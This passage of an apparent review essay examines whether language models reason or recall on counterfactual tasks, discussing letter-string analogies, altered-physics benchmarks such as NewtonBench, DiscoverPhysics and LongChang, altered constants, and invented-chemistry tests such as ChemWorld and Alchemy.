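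Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the altered problems test counting as well as analogy. In their view, a solver has to convert each letter to its position in the new alphabet, and language models are known to be bad at counting items in a list. They let GPT-4 write and run programs, which it used to look up positions. Half of the problems involved moving a letter one place along the alphabet, and the other half involved moving it two places.

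Without programs, GPT-4 did much worse than people. When it used programs, the difference was no longer statistically significant (P = 0.496, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about half the time). The result was nearly the same with a newly shuffled alphabet, which makes it unlikely that GPT-4 had seen the published problems in training.

The error counts in the reply imply that GPT-4 with programs solved 40 of 60 problems with steps of one place and 30 of 60 with steps of two. It solved 64 of the 80 problems in four of the six categories, but only 6 of the 20 that required sorting and none of the 20 that required repairing a sequence with one letter out of place. Of its 50 errors, 23 followed another valid rule. Accepting those answers would raise its score from 58% to 78%, but human scores would rise too, because about 39% of the human errors that Lewis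 and Mitchell examined also followed another rule.

Lewis and Mitchell reject the counting explanation. They argue that a person can see which letter follows b in a reordered alphabet without knowing that b is the sixth letter, and that they wanted to test whether "next" and "previous" are understood in a new order. They add that turning letters into numbers helped less with sorting and repairing sequences, and that Webb and colleagues did not try the program-writing version on symbol alphabets.

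The experiment with programs doesn't settle whether counting was the cause, because it changed more than one thing. Without programs, GPT-4 had to give only the answer, and the setting that controls randomness was at zero. With programs, it could write out its reasoning, and the setting was at its default of one. Writing out the steps may explain some of the improvement. There is some evidence that counting mattered. On one type of problem with steps of two places, GPT-4 got nine of ten wrong, and in those nine it had not used a program to measure the gap. A cleaner test would print each letter's position next to it in the prompt, which would remove the need to count without adding programs or written reasoning.

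Even after that test, the two sides would still disagree about what counts as the same reasoning. Webb and colleagues don't consider the altered problems a fair match for the ordinary ones, because they see finding letters in a list as a separate skill that gets in the way, much as poor eyesight would in a reading test. Lewis and Mitchell consider the match fair because working with an unfamiliar order is part of what makes an analogy abstract. They seem to have the better case for steps of one place, since GPT-4 could name the next letter almost perfectly. The counting explanation is more plausible for steps of two. All the models date from 2022 to early 2024 and none had special training for reasoning, so the dispute now matters more for how to interpret a drop in score than for what current models can do.

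### People also reason worse against their beliefs

People's scores did not fall with shuffled alphabets, but they do fall when a problem's content contradicts what people believe. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) describe this as a known feature of human reasoning and tested language models for it in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*. They kept each problem's logical structure fixed and varied whether its content agreed with real-world knowledge, contradicted it or was nonsense. According to EurekAlert!'s caption to a figure from the study, both people and models were generally more accurate when the content agreed with that knowledge than when it contradicted it or was arbitrary.

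People lose points on arguments with unbelievable content, but hardly anyone would conclude that they can't reason or that they had memorized the answers to the believable ones. Their beliefs interfere with an ability they have. The same may be true of a model, which makes a drop in its score weaker evidence that it can't reason.

A drop of this kind can still mean that the ordinary score overstates the solver's reasoning ability. A solver that accepts believable conclusions will be right whenever the believable conclusion also follows from the premises, without using logic or remembering the question. Wu and colleagues found signs of this in their logic task, where models did better when the correct verdict agreed with what the models had said about the truth of the conclusion. Beliefs can therefore cause a drop by raising the score on the ordinary version as well as by lowering it on the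 altered one.

Testing people on the same material gives a rough idea of how much of a drop to expect from the material itself. Lewis and Mitchell rewrote the correct stories in their analogy test so that their sentences no longer resembled those in the original story. GPT-4's score fell from 86% to 72%, and people's fell from 78% to 70%. More than half of GPT-4's 14-point drop could therefore reflect something that also affects people, such as the loss of a helpful resemblance. The remaining 5 or 6 points might be specific to GPT-4.

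The comparison is imperfect, because people and models can find the same change difficult for different reasons. People have limited patience and working memory, while a model may struggle with how its input is divided into tokens. Wu and colleagues suggest that people might also do worse on unfamiliar versions under a time limit, but could adapt with enough time to think and revise. They did not test people on their eleven tasks, so nobody knows how far human scores would fall in base 9.

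### When the score does not fall

A small test can easily miss a real drop. Lewis and Mitchell found that GPT-4 gave five fewer correct answers out of 36 when they rewrote the stories, but they caution that 18 sets of stories are too few to tell whether its drop was really larger than people's. If the 36 answers are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change in GPT-4's score runs from a rise of about 5 percentage points to a fall of about 32.

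Larger tests can miss a lot of recall too. Suppose a model's true scores are 0.90 on the ordinary version and 0.82 on the altered one, and a tester uses 100 separate items for each. The difference would be statistically significant less than half the time. Yet if the versions are equally hard, the formula gives m = 0.08 ÷ 0.18, or 0.44, so the model recalled almost half of the answers on the ordinary version. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.90 to 0.85, the tester would need nearly 700 items in each version. Using the same items in both versions usually reduces that number, because the tester can compare the results item by item.

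Even a very large test may show no drop when scores are very high or very low. A model that can reason out every item scores 100% on both versions, whatever share of the ordinary answers it recalled. Its score on the altered version is still good evidence that it can do the task, even though m remains unknown. Scores can also be too low for a drop to appear. On Lewis and Mitchell's hardest letter strings, scores stayed roughly level across the ordinary and shuffled alphabets, but people averaged only 26% and the GPT models between 8% and 20%, so the level scores are no evidence of robust reasoning.

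A model can also keep its score without reasoning about the altered task. Wu and colleagues describe a model that has memorized a logic problem about dogs and meets it again with "headphones" in place of "dogs". The model could change the word back and recall the answer without reasoning about headphones. They suspect that such shortcuts helped to keep scores high in their logic task. In their drawing task, they prevented the equivalent shortcut by forbidding commands that rotate a finished picture. The altered version may also be in the training data, since drawings of upside-down objects probably exist online. A high score on an altered task is therefore most convincing when the alteration is rare, has no simple translation back to the ordinary version and changes the answer to every item.

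## Can models work out the laws of a world with altered physics?

The best models can often find an altered law when researchers tell them which quantities it involves and ask for the formula. They usually fail when they can't see something important in the world, and they rarely establish a law when nobody asks them to look for one. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 cover this range, from a request for a single equation to a room of objects with no task.

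### One equation with known variables

Zheng and colleagues give the model the most help. In their test, NewtonBench, they tell the model which quantities the hidden law depends on, and it has to find the formula that connects them. It picks a value for each quantity, runs the experiment, reads the result and repeats this until it submits an equation.

The 108 altered laws have three levels of difficulty. An easy law differs from the real one by one or two changes, a medium law adds one or two more, and a hard law another one or two. Each law appears in three settings, which makes 324 tasks. In the simplest setting, the experiment returns the output of the hidden law itself. In the "simple system" and the "complex system", the hidden law is one step in a longer calculation. In these two settings, the model gets all the other equations but only the final output.

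Suppose the hidden law determines the force on a 3-kilogram body, but the model is told only that the body, starting from rest, moves at 4 metres per second after 2 seconds. If the force is constant, it equals mass times speed divided by time, or 6 newtons. The model has to infer the force from the motion in this way for each experiment before it can determine how the force depends on distance.

Zheng and colleagues score the submitted equation for structural recovery and predictive fit. For structural recovery, the equation must be mathematically equivalent to the hidden law, apart from the values of physical constants. Another language model judges this, and its judgments matched those of human experts 98.3% of the time. For predictive fit, the researchers compare the logarithms of the predicted and true outputs, so a twofold error counts about the same for any large output. GPT-5's average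 error was 0.25, so its predictions of large outputs were typically off by a factor of about 1.3. GPT-4.1's error of 3.82 corresponds to a factor of about 46.

The table shows the percentage of laws that six of the eleven models recovered, averaged over four runs. Each of the four middle columns covers 36 tasks.

| Model | Law alone, easy | Law alone, hard | Complex system, easy law | Complex system, hard law | All 324 tasks |
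|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.3 | 87.5 | 72.9 | 40.3 | 75.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 89.6 | 60.4 | 50.0 | 4.9 | 53.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.1 | 40.3 | 41.0 | 5.6 | 50.6 |
| o4-mini | 88.9 | 52.8 | 47.2 | 2.8 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.2 | 36.8 | 40.3 | 2.8 | 43.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.7 | 1.4 | 6.9 | 0.7 | 5.8 |

GPT-5 did fairly well when only the law was hard or only the system was complex. Its score fell by 3 percentage points with a hard law and by 17 with a complex system, but by 50 with both. The other reasoning-trained models in the table recovered almost no hard laws in complex systems. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

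A hard law is further from the real one than an easy law is, but it is also a more complicated formula. Zheng and colleagues say that both contribute to the difficulty, so the drop in scores from easy to hard laws doesn't measure recall. The high scores on easy laws are more informative, because a model that simply recited the real law would fail every task. Five of the six models must therefore have used the results of their experiments.

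Scores fell sharply when Zheng and colleagues added even a little random error to the measurements. *DiscoverPhysics* describes the effect as a halving of performance. Small errors can make an exact formula hard to identify. In the earlier example of gravity with an exponent of 1.5, a 5% error in the ratio found by doubling the distance would put the exponent anywhere between 1.43 and 1.57, a range that fits several formulas. Comparing distances that differ by a factor of 100 would narrow the range to between 1.49 and 1.51 with the same 5% error. A model that fails with noisy data may therefore be choosing its experiments badly. NewtonBench scores are hard to compare unless researchers state the noise level. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026), for example, ran the tasks without noise.

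Zheng and colleagues also let the models write and run programs, expecting that help with calculation would leave more capacity for discovery. Weaker models did better with this tool, but stronger ones did worse. The researchers think the stronger models did worse because they stopped exploring too early and used their programs to tune formulas that were only roughly right.

### Rules from everyday descriptions

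Zhang gives the model 10 to 12 short descriptions of what a careful observer would see, and the model has to propose the smallest set of rules that explains them all. It gets no list of variables and no experiments. In the world where force equals mass times velocity, one description says that a block moves at full speed the instant a steady pull begins. The model is not allowed to use words such as "mass", "energy" or "friction", even to say that they don't apply.

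The second of his three worlds follows Aristotle's physics, in which heavier things fall faster, a cart stops when nobody pushes it, and smoke rises because its natural place is above. This theory appears often in models' training data, but nearly always as an example of a mistake. In the third world, Decay World, every measurable quantity in a closed system shrinks by 1% per second, without friction or any other cause. This applies to the swing of a spring, the temperature of a sealed cup, the rate of a spinning top and the radius of an orbit. A spring's swing falls from 10 centimetres to about 3.7 in 100 seconds, because 0.99^100 is about 0.37.

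Each trial has four stages. The model infers the rules (induction), rewrites them so that someone else could apply them (formulation), uses them in new situations (prediction) and looks for errors in its own work (review). Each stage runs in a new session, where the model sees only its earlier written answers, not its reasoning. A trial passes if the first three stages are correct. In the first two worlds, the rules must also be well organised, without repetition or invented mechanisms. Zhang reports the review separately.

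He ran Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro five times each in every world. Six of 15 trials passed in the first world, six in Aristotle's and none in Decay World.

These totals are low partly because a single fault fails a trial. In the first world, GPT-5.5 got the physics right in all five trials but failed three of them because its rules were repetitive or poorly organised. If only the physics had counted, 9 of the 15 trials would have passed. Gemini's failures there were more serious, since in four of its five trials it read the observations as evidence for the real law, F = ma.

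In Aristotle's world, the models reverted to modern physics in smaller ways. Claude described some bodies as "denser", an idea Zhang had tried to exclude by banning the word "density". In another trial, it predicted how a feather would fall in an airless chamber, when it should have said that such a chamber is impossible. The feather prediction shows modern physics replacing the altered theory, but "denser" may be only a choice of words.

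The errors in Decay World have a clearer pattern. The models made 60 numerical predictions there, four in each trial. All 60 had the right direction of change, but in 23 the amount was wrong because the model had used a relation from standard physics. Most often, it assumed that energy was what decayed and calculated the other quantities from that.

The spring example shows how this goes wrong. In real physics, a spring's energy is proportional to the square of its swing. If the energy falls by 1% per second, the swing falls by only about half a percent per second, and after 100 seconds it is 6.0 centimetres instead of 3.7. The swing shrinks in both answers, so a test of only the direction of change would miss the mistake.

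Predicting the right direction is weak evidence of reasoning in Decay World, where the only unusual rule is that things decline. The 23 wrong amounts are better evidence, because the rule stated in each answer differs from the rule used in its calculation. None of the 45 numerical predictions in the F = mv world had this fault. It may occur in Decay World because real formulas link energy to swing, spin and orbit, which makes it easy to revert to familiar physics.

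The all-or-nothing rule also exaggerates how badly the models did in Decay World. They got 37 of the 60 amounts right, or 62%. If the four predictions in a trial were independent, a model with that success rate would get all four right only about 15% of the time. But the models also had trouble with induction, failing that stage in 8 of 15 trials. In four of those eight, the model's first mistake was not tying the spring, the cup, the top and the orbit to a single rate.

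The models were poor at finding their own mistakes. Across the three worlds, 30 trials contained an error in the first three stages, and in 22 of them the model's review found none.

Five trials per model are too few to rank the models or the worlds. Even if the 15 trials in a world were independent, six passes would be consistent with a true pass rate anywhere from 16% to 68%, and zero passes with a rate as high as 22%. Zhang is the study's only author, so the worlds and the marking rules reflect one person's judgment. He locked the predictions and criteria before running the trials, which limited his freedom to adjust them, and he released the full records. Two language models, a Claude and a GPT, marked the answers, and a person reviewed their disagreements if these exceeded 25%. Both judges come from companies whose models were tested, whereas Gemini, which did worst, was not a judge.

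### Experiments on moving particles

*DiscoverPhysics* also lets the model run experiments, but doesn't reveal which features of the world matter. Each of its 22 worlds simulates particles that move under a hidden law. In some, the force fades unusually quickly or slowly with distance. In others, it changes over time or comes partly from particles that the model can't see. The model is told that the physics may differ from ours, but not how, and is asked to deduce the law.

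The model has up to 16 rounds. In each, it places test particles, chooses how they start moving and says when to measure them. In many worlds, it also sets their charges, numbers that determine how strongly they exert or respond to the force. The simulator returns their positions and velocities with some random error. The model can also propose a law and have a program find the constants that fit the data best.

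Two of Claude Opus 4.7's sessions in the same world show how much the choice of experiments matters. The force there alternates between attraction and repulsion in a cycle of four time units. In the first session, the model began with a broad set of positions and times and noticed that the particles' velocities went up and down. In round 2, it measured over much longer times to find the pattern. In round 3, it concluded that the force depends on time and requested a fit to check this. The fit supported this conclusion, and the model submitted the correct law in round 4.

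The second session differed only in the random seed, which affects the model's choice of words. The model again began with a broad set of measurements, but it focused on the early part of the motion and guessed an attraction that weakens with distance and stays constant over time. It then measured over very short times, where that guess works well. In the first tenth of a time unit of a cycle, for example, the force's strength changes by only about 1%. Its request for a fit failed because of an error, so it tried even shorter times. It became confident and submitted the wrong law in round 5, with 11 rounds left.

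To pass, the model must submit a law, written as a program, and an explanation of the physics. The law must predict the paths of new particles with a mean squared error below 10% of the normal variation in those paths. The explanation must score at least 9 out of 10 from Claude Opus 4.6, which grades it using marking instructions written by people. The researchers require both because a formula can fit the data without identifying what causes the motion.

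Either part can also fail a model that understands most of the physics. In a world with a simple inverse-square force, GPT-5.5 found the right law in four of five attempts but failed because its program went wrong when a particle passed straight through the centre. In another world, the open model Qwen 3.5 submitted an inverse-square law whose predictions were almost perfect, but its explanation scored 5 out of 10. The judge marked it down for not recognising a "fractional" version of the usual equation for a force field. With an exponent of one half, that equation gives exactly an inverse-square force in two dimensions, with a constant of 0.159. Qwen's first estimate of the constant was 0.16, so it may have lost marks despite finding the right law.

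Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the eleven models, passing 26.4% of the worlds on a single attempt and 50.0% when one success in five attempts was enough. GPT-5.5 passed 21.7% and 36.4%, respectively. None of the others passed more than 9.1% with five attempts, and four passed none. Summarizing the best result as "about half" is generous, because a scientist in a new world wouldn't know which of five answers was correct. The judge is also a Claude model, but it preferred GPT-5.5's explanations when the models had only 2, 4 or 8 rounds.

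Claude and GPT-5.5, the two leading models, failed most consistently in worlds with hidden structure. One world has three kinds of particle that look alike but exert forces of different strengths, and one kind repels instead of attracting. In all ten attempts, the models submitted a law in which every particle exerts the same force. Another world contains ten invisible particles, but neither model ever proposed that anything was invisible. GPT-5.5 instead invented a general pull towards the centre. In one attempt, Claude measured an acceleration 6.7 times larger than the visible particles could produce and attributed this to noise and chaotic motion.

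The researchers repeated the test with random starting positions to separate poor experiments from poor reasoning. The model still saw the results and proposed the laws. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both did better when they chose their own experiments, so they were choosing informative ones. Claude kept improving with more rounds. After the fourth round, GPT-5.5's predictions became more accurate, but its pass rate hardly rose. The researchers suspect that GPT-5.5 settles on a law early and then refines its constants.

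The open models did about as well with experiments they chose as with random ones. They may choose no better than chance, or they may be unable to learn much from any experiment. Giving them the experiments that Claude chose would help distinguish these explanations, because a model that reasons well but chooses experiments badly should then improve.

The researchers also looked for the main cause of each of 50 failures by the two leading models. Claude's most common problem, in 8 of its 30 failures, was not designing experiments that could distinguish between rival explanations. This was the main cause in only 1 of GPT-5.5's 20 failures. GPT-5.5 usually failed because it never considered the right kind of law (9 failures) or wrote a program that broke down when particles came close together (8). Claude classified the failures itself, so the counts are only a rough guide.

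Good experiments can also make up for noise. In a world with 26 particles, Claude's explanations still scored well when the random error was ten times the usual level. Its written reasoning shows that it recognised the noise and planned longer measurements and repeated runs to average. But in a world with two particles, the scores of both leading models fell sharply once the error exceeded four times the usual level.

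### A room with no task

In all three of these studies, the models were instructed to find a rule. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed that instruction. Their test, LongChang, puts the model in a simulated room with balls, boxes and sometimes coloured floor tiles, and tells it to explore freely and report what it learns. The model can push, throw, hold and move objects, wait, and build tools such as a pendulum. It has up to 100 turns and can stop early.

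One of the 15 rooms has ordinary physics, and each of the other 14 has a single altered law. For example, heavier objects fall more slowly in one room, and balls swap colours when they touch in another. The model receives no hint that anything is unusual, so it has to notice the effect, decide that it is worth investigating and work out how to test it.

Another language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, first checks whether each report gives the correct law, including the objects it affects and the conditions under which it applies. It then checks whether the recorded experiments support every claim in the report at the level of certainty expressed. A report counts as a discovery only if it passes both checks, which rules out correct guesses without experimental support and cautious, well-supported descriptions of only part of the effect.

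GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 16.7% of its runs in the altered rooms, and the other eleven models made none. The percentages are consistent with 42 runs per model, three in each altered room, so Astra made seven discoveries.

The gap between Astra and the others comes mostly from the evidence in their reports. Astra stated the correct law in 8 runs and Claude Opus 5 in 7, so the two were almost equally good at finding laws. But the judge accepted the evidence in 41 of Astra's 42 reports and in none of Claude's. When Astra failed, it had usually found only part of the law. In a room where red balls attract one another, for instance, it showed this for the balls it had tested, but not how the force changes with distance or whether other red balls behave the same way.

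A single unsupported claim makes a report fail the evidence check, which may penalise models that explore for longer and claim more. Claude used 86 turns on average and Astra 39. The judge is an OpenAI model and may also favour reports written in the style of its own family. The two models with the most supported reports, Astra and GPT-5.6 Luna, are both OpenAI models. The study used no human markers, so nobody knows how often a person would have agreed with the judge.

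In one room, a constant force pushes the red ball north, but pushing or throwing any object turns that force off for ten seconds. Astra was holding a blue ball and planning a collision when the red ball started moving by itself. It postponed the collision, timed the delay and found that pushing the blue ball also stopped the red one. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart but continued with its original plan. It averaged only 11 turns and stopped early in every run.

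Astra's best experiment was in the room where balls swap colours. A red ball and a blue ball had collided twice, and their colours had changed and then changed back. Either the balls were exchanging colours, or each was flipping between red and blue. Astra then made two red balls collide. Both would stay red if they exchanged colours, but turn blue if each flipped. They stayed red, which ruled out flipping.

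Yang and colleagues then told Astra that laws might differ from ordinary physics, asked it to find any that did, and gave it a clue about the particular room. It made discoveries in 12 of 42 runs (28.6%) and used fewer turns. This suggests that some of its failures came from not knowing what to look for, although a difference of five runs could easily be chance. Because Astra got the instruction and the clue together, the result doesn't show how much either helped.

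The other changes suggest that being able to build tools helped more than having extra turns. Astra used about 40 turns whether its limit was 100 or 500, and the higher limit did not lead to more discoveries. When it could not build tools, it made two discoveries instead of seven, though these numbers are also small.

The room with ordinary physics tests for false alarms. A model that reported strange laws everywhere might sometimes be right, but its reports would be useless. The judge rejected 13 of the 36 reports from this room (36.1%). DeepSeek's Flash model, for example, claimed that a grey tile had less friction than the rest of the floor because a ball travelled further on it after an equal push. The ball was already moving before each push, so its starting speed could explain the difference. Some of the 13 reports gave a poorly supported account of ordinary physics without claiming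 that a law had changed, so the rate of false alarms may be lower than 36.1%. None of the rejected reports came from Astra or Claude Opus 5.

### Noticing, testing and explaining an anomaly

The studies used different models, laws and marking rules, so comparing scores between them doesn't show how much difference guidance makes. For example, GPT-5's 75.9% on NewtonBench and Astra's 16.7% in LongChang measure very different achievements. Comparisons within each study are more useful, and they suggest that models have different problems with noticing an anomaly, testing it and explaining it.

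Failing to notice anomalies is an obstacle for some models, but probably not the largest one for the strongest. Astra failed 30 of 42 runs even after being told to look for an altered law and given a clue. Models also notice anomalies and then dismiss them, as Claude did with an acceleration 6.7 times too large. Nobody has tried the same guidance on the other eleven models in LongChang, so it isn't clear how many of their failures began with something they overlooked.

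The strongest models can design good tests, but they don't do it reliably. Astra's collision between two red balls and Claude's first session with the alternating force could each have shown that the model's idea was wrong. In its second session, Claude kept taking measurements that were almost certain to agree with its idea. An average score doesn't show this inconsistency, which matters most to someone who has only one attempt.

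Models seem to struggle most when explaining an anomaly requires a kind of law they have not already considered. They assumed that energy was decaying although nothing in the observations indicated it, and that similar particles exert equal forces although one kind was repelling the others. Their laws often fit part of the data, so they had little reason to look further. Extra conditions make the task harder. Yang and colleagues altered the room with the northward force so that a blue ball inside a grey square also blocked the force. Astra detected the red ball's movement but did not connect it with the blue ball's position. It failed all three runs in the altered room, after succeeding in one of three in the original.

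## When does altering a constant or a chemical rule make a usable test?

An altered constant or rule makes a usable test when the rules in the question determine the answer and that answer differs from the real one. In the simulated worlds of NewtonBench and LongChang, a program computes the consequences of a changed law. Someone writing a question has to work them out by hand, which is difficult because scientific laws depend on one another. If the writer changes one law and says nothing about the others, several answers may be defensible.

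### Surface gravity and substitution

The simplest alteration gives a familiar constant a new value. On Earth, a falling object gains about 9.8 metres per second of speed every second. A question might lower this figure to 5 and ask how long a stone takes to fall 40 metres. The time is √(2h/g), where h is the height and g is the surface gravity, so the answer changes from about 2.9 seconds to 4. A model can't recall the 4, but it only has to put a new number into a familiar formula. Textbooks include the same exercise for the Moon and other planets, where surface gravity really does differ from Earth's.

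Questions that go beyond the formula may have no single answer. Suppose surface gravity is half its real value, and the task is to work out how long the Moon takes to orbit the Earth. Surface gravity is proportional to the Earth's mass divided by the square of its radius. If the Earth has half its real mass and the same radius, the Moon's orbit takes about 40% longer. If the Earth has its real mass but a radius 41% larger, surface gravity is still halved, but the orbit takes the same time as now. Both worlds fit the question, so its author has to say what made gravity weaker.

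### Constants with units and pure numbers

Changing a constant that has units may not describe a different world. Duff (2014), in *How fundamental are fundamental constants?*, argues that the value of such a constant depends on the rulers and clocks used to measure it. Light travels at about 300 million metres per second, or exactly one light-year per year. Duff compares asking whether the speed of light has changed over cosmic history to asking whether the number of litres in a gallon has changed.

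The fine-structure constant, α, which measures the strength of the electromagnetic force, is different because it is a pure number, about 1/137 in any system of units. In the units Duff uses, it equals e²/ħc, where e is the charge of the electron, ħ is Planck's constant (which sets the scale of quantum effects) and c is the speed of light.

Suppose, for example, that c, e² and the gravitational constant G are all halved, while ħ, the masses of particles and every pure number stay the same. Atoms are then twice as wide, because their width is proportional to ħ²/e² for a given electron mass. Atomic clocks run four times slower, because their period is proportional to ħ³/e⁴. By our standards, light covers half the usual distance in a second. But the inhabitants' second lasts four of ours and their metre is two of ours, so they measure the speed of light as 4 × ½ ÷ 2 = 1 times its usual value.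 No experiment inside that world would reveal the change.

If the electron's charge stays the same instead, slower light greatly changes how atoms behave. *Trialogue on the number of fundamental constants* (Duff, Okun and Veneziano, 2002) discusses popular stories by the physicist George Gamow and another author, in which light is about as slow as a car or a bicycle but everyday life is otherwise normal. Okun objects that if atoms keep their size and the electron keeps its mass and charge, slower light makes α larger and drastically changes atomic behavior. Duff agrees that a world with a different α would not be like ours, but attributes the difference to α, not to the speed of light.

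If the speed of light were 5 metres per second, a bicycle's pace, the fine-structure constant α would be more than 400,000. By the formula in the debate, proton decay would become energetically favourable once α exceeded √2, which is less than 200 times its real value. Ordinary matter would probably not survive in the world of the stories, so a question about what a cyclist would see there has no coherent answer unless the author overrides much of physics.

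Duff's critics think a change in a constant with units can be real. In *Comment on the Variation of Fundamental Constants*, Moffat argues that such constants stop being mere conversion factors once they vary in space or time, and that varying e, ħ or c would have different, measurable effects. The physicist Paul Davies, whom Duff quotes, says a laboratory could measure the speed of light tomorrow and get a different value from today's. Duff replies that the result would depend on the instruments. With one choice of ruler and clock, the measured speed is always 1. With a ruler and clock based on atoms, it is 1/α, so a laboratory using them would really be measuring α.

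Another critic, John Barrow, accepts that choosing which constant varies has no experimental meaning by itself, but argues that a theory's detailed equations can make one choice simpler than the others. His argument is reasonable, but it requires a whole theory, which a test question rarely provides. Duff also says that simply replacing a constant with a varying quantity doesn't produce a workable theory. The theory needs a new field with its own equations, and these change other predictions.

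Physicists also disagree about how many constants with units are fundamental. Okun says three, Veneziano at most two and Duff none. In *The number of fundamental constants from a spacetime-based perspective* (2023), Matsas, Pleitez and colleagues arrive at one for relativistic spacetimes. Test writers don't need to settle this because, according to Veneziano, all three sides of the original debate agree that physics ultimately deals with pure numbers.

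The safest approach is to alter a pure number, or to list everything that stays fixed when a constant with units changes. The exponent in the altered law of gravity is a pure number, so changing it changes the physics in any system of units. Altering the fine-structure constant, α, would also change the physics, but the consequences would spread through all of atomic physics and chemistry, and few authors could work them out well enough to write an answer key.

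### Three electrons in an orbital

Chemical rules have the same problem of hidden consequences. The following example is an illustration, not a published test. In a simple picture of the atom, electrons occupy orbitals that hold up to two each. Atoms are unusually unreactive when they have just enough electrons to complete a shell, a group of orbitals that fill together. The first three shells have one, four and four orbitals, so they are complete at 2, 10 and 18 electrons, in helium, neon and argon. If every orbital held three electrons and the filling order stayed the same, the shells would be complete at 3, 15 and 27 electrons instead.

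If each orbital held three electrons instead of two, a question about element 16 could separate reasoning from recall. Element 16 would have one electron more than a complete shell, as sodium does in our world, but a model that relied on recall would identify it as sulfur and say that it has six outer electrons. A question about element 54 would be useless, because the element would have a complete shell under either rule. The fourth period would fill nine orbitals with 27 electrons, bringing the total to 54, and the real element 54, xenon, also has a complete shell. A model could also get every answer by multiplying the real electron counts by 1.5, so the test depends less on reasoning about orbitals than it seems to.

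A rule that each orbital holds three electrons doesn't determine how many electrons make a bond. In real hydrogen gas, two atoms share two electrons, which fill an orbital. If a bond in the altered world still takes two electrons, hydrogen gas is still H₂. If a bond takes a full orbital, three atoms might share three electrons and form H₃. Both answers are consistent with the rule, so the question is as ambiguous as some of the letter-string analogies.

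To calculate which molecule is more stable, a chemist would first have to know why an orbital can hold three electrons. The real limit is two because an electron's spin has two possible values and no two electrons in an atom can be in exactly the same state. The obvious alteration, a third spin value, would remove the limit altogether unless the test writer also changed the law that links spin to exclusion. A particle with three spin values has whole-number spin, and only particles with half-integer spin exclude one another from the same state. Okun notes in his part of the debate with Duff and colleagues that particles with whole-number spin tend to gather in the same state.

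The unchanged filling order is an assumption too. The order depends partly on how electrons repel one another and shield the nucleus, and both effects would change with three electrons in each orbital. The author can declare that the order is the same and that a bond takes three electrons. But questions about the shapes of molecules or the strength of acids would need further declarations, and each might conflict with an earlier one.

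### ChemWorld and the simulator remedy

A simulator removes this ambiguity because a program calculates the result of every experiment that the model can perform, so the designer doesn't need to foresee the consequences of a changed law. But the program can't calculate the effects of anything it doesn't represent, so a simulator without molecular shapes can't test reasoning about them. The program may also implement a different law from the one its designer intended. LongChang, by Yang and colleagues, uses automated tests to check that newly generated rooms follow their stated laws, and rooms that fail go back for revision.

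*ChemWorld* (Qiu, Li and Wang, 2026) applies this approach to chemistry, using a simulated laboratory built from components for processes such as reactions, heating, crystallization, distillation and electrochemistry. The AI system running the experiments has access to the task, the permitted operations, the instruments and its remaining supplies. The chemical laws and the materials' properties are hidden, so a researcher can change one law and leave everything visible the same.

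Before a world runs, a program checks it for faults such as missing components, mismatched units and two components that control the same quantity. Qiu and colleagues submitted seven deliberately faulty worlds, and the program rejected all of them. These checks cover only how the simulator is built, so they can't show that an altered law agrees with the rest of real chemistry.

Qiu and colleagues made two alterations and ran each with three random seeds, which gave six pairs of worlds. Both worlds in a pair had the same sequence of actions and the same random noise. One alteration changes how a substance divides between two liquids that don't mix, such as oil and water. Normally, this depends on K, the ratio of the substance's concentrations in the two liquids. The altered law replaces K with K^1.75. In a simplified example with equal volumes of oil and water, if K is 4, 80% of the substance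 ends up in the oil. Under the altered law, the ratio is about 11.3 and the share is 92%. If K is 1, nothing changes, because 1 to any power is 1.

The other alteration swaps the hidden properties of two electrolytes, the conducting materials in an electrochemical cell, but keeps their labels. In all six pairs, the change had the expected effect on the measurements and exceeded a preset threshold. More product ended up in the organic liquid after the first alteration, and the cell became less efficient after the second.

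The first alteration has a similar weakness to changed units. In ordinary thermodynamics, K depends exponentially on an energy difference between the two liquids, so raising K to the power 1.75 has the same effect as multiplying that difference by 1.75. Someone who studied a single unfamiliar compound couldn't tell whether the law had changed or the compound had a strong preference for oil. They could detect the altered law only by finding the same exponent in several compounds whose ordinary behaviour they already knew.

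*ChemWorld* reports no model scores. Qiu and colleagues ran the altered pairs with fixed sequences of actions and leave comparisons between AI systems to later work. One AI agent completed a 15-step experiment in a separate distillation world, but only to show that an agent could operate the laboratory. The simulator also uses textbook equations for reaction rates and electrode voltages, so a model could still recall most of the chemistry it needed. Qiu and colleagues don't claim that their worlds fully reproduce real chemical systems.

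### Scores in invented chemistries

There is less evidence on how models handle altered chemistry than on how they handle altered physics, where several studies publish both their altered laws and the scores of current models. *Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021) describes a forerunner built by DeepMind, a video game in which the player dips stones into potions to make them more valuable. The potions' effects, the possible stones and the stones' values together form a "chemistry", and each game draws one of 167,424 possible chemistries at random. A game lasts ten rounds, so the player can experiment early and use the results later.

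Some principles hold in every game. For example, potions come in pairs with opposite effects, so a player who knows this and sees the red potion make a stone larger can infer that the green one makes it smaller. Because the game is small and its rules are complete, Wang and colleagues could program an "ideal observer" that tracks every chemistry consistent with the results so far. It averaged 284.4 points per game, compared with 145.7 for a simple program that dipped stones at random until they reached their highest value.

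The two AI agents scored 140.2 and 156.2 after training on more than four million games each. The better agent closed less than 8% of the gap between the random program and the ideal observer. It did no better in a version that replaced the images and movement with lists of symbols, so seeing and handling the objects was not its main problem. Its actions revealed enough information to work out the chemistry, but the agent didn't use it. When Wang and colleagues told the agent the chemistry in the symbolic version, its score rose almost to the ideal observer's.

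Neither agent was a language model, so these scores are weak evidence about current systems. Agents of that period could also do better. Extra training in predicting features of the game brought scores in the symbolic version close to the ideal, and *A model-based approach to meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports significant improvements in that version with an agent that plans ahead. *Alchemy* is more useful as an example of test design, since every question has a definite answer and the designers can calculate a near-ideal score. But its stones and potions have no atoms or energy, so it involves little real chemistry.

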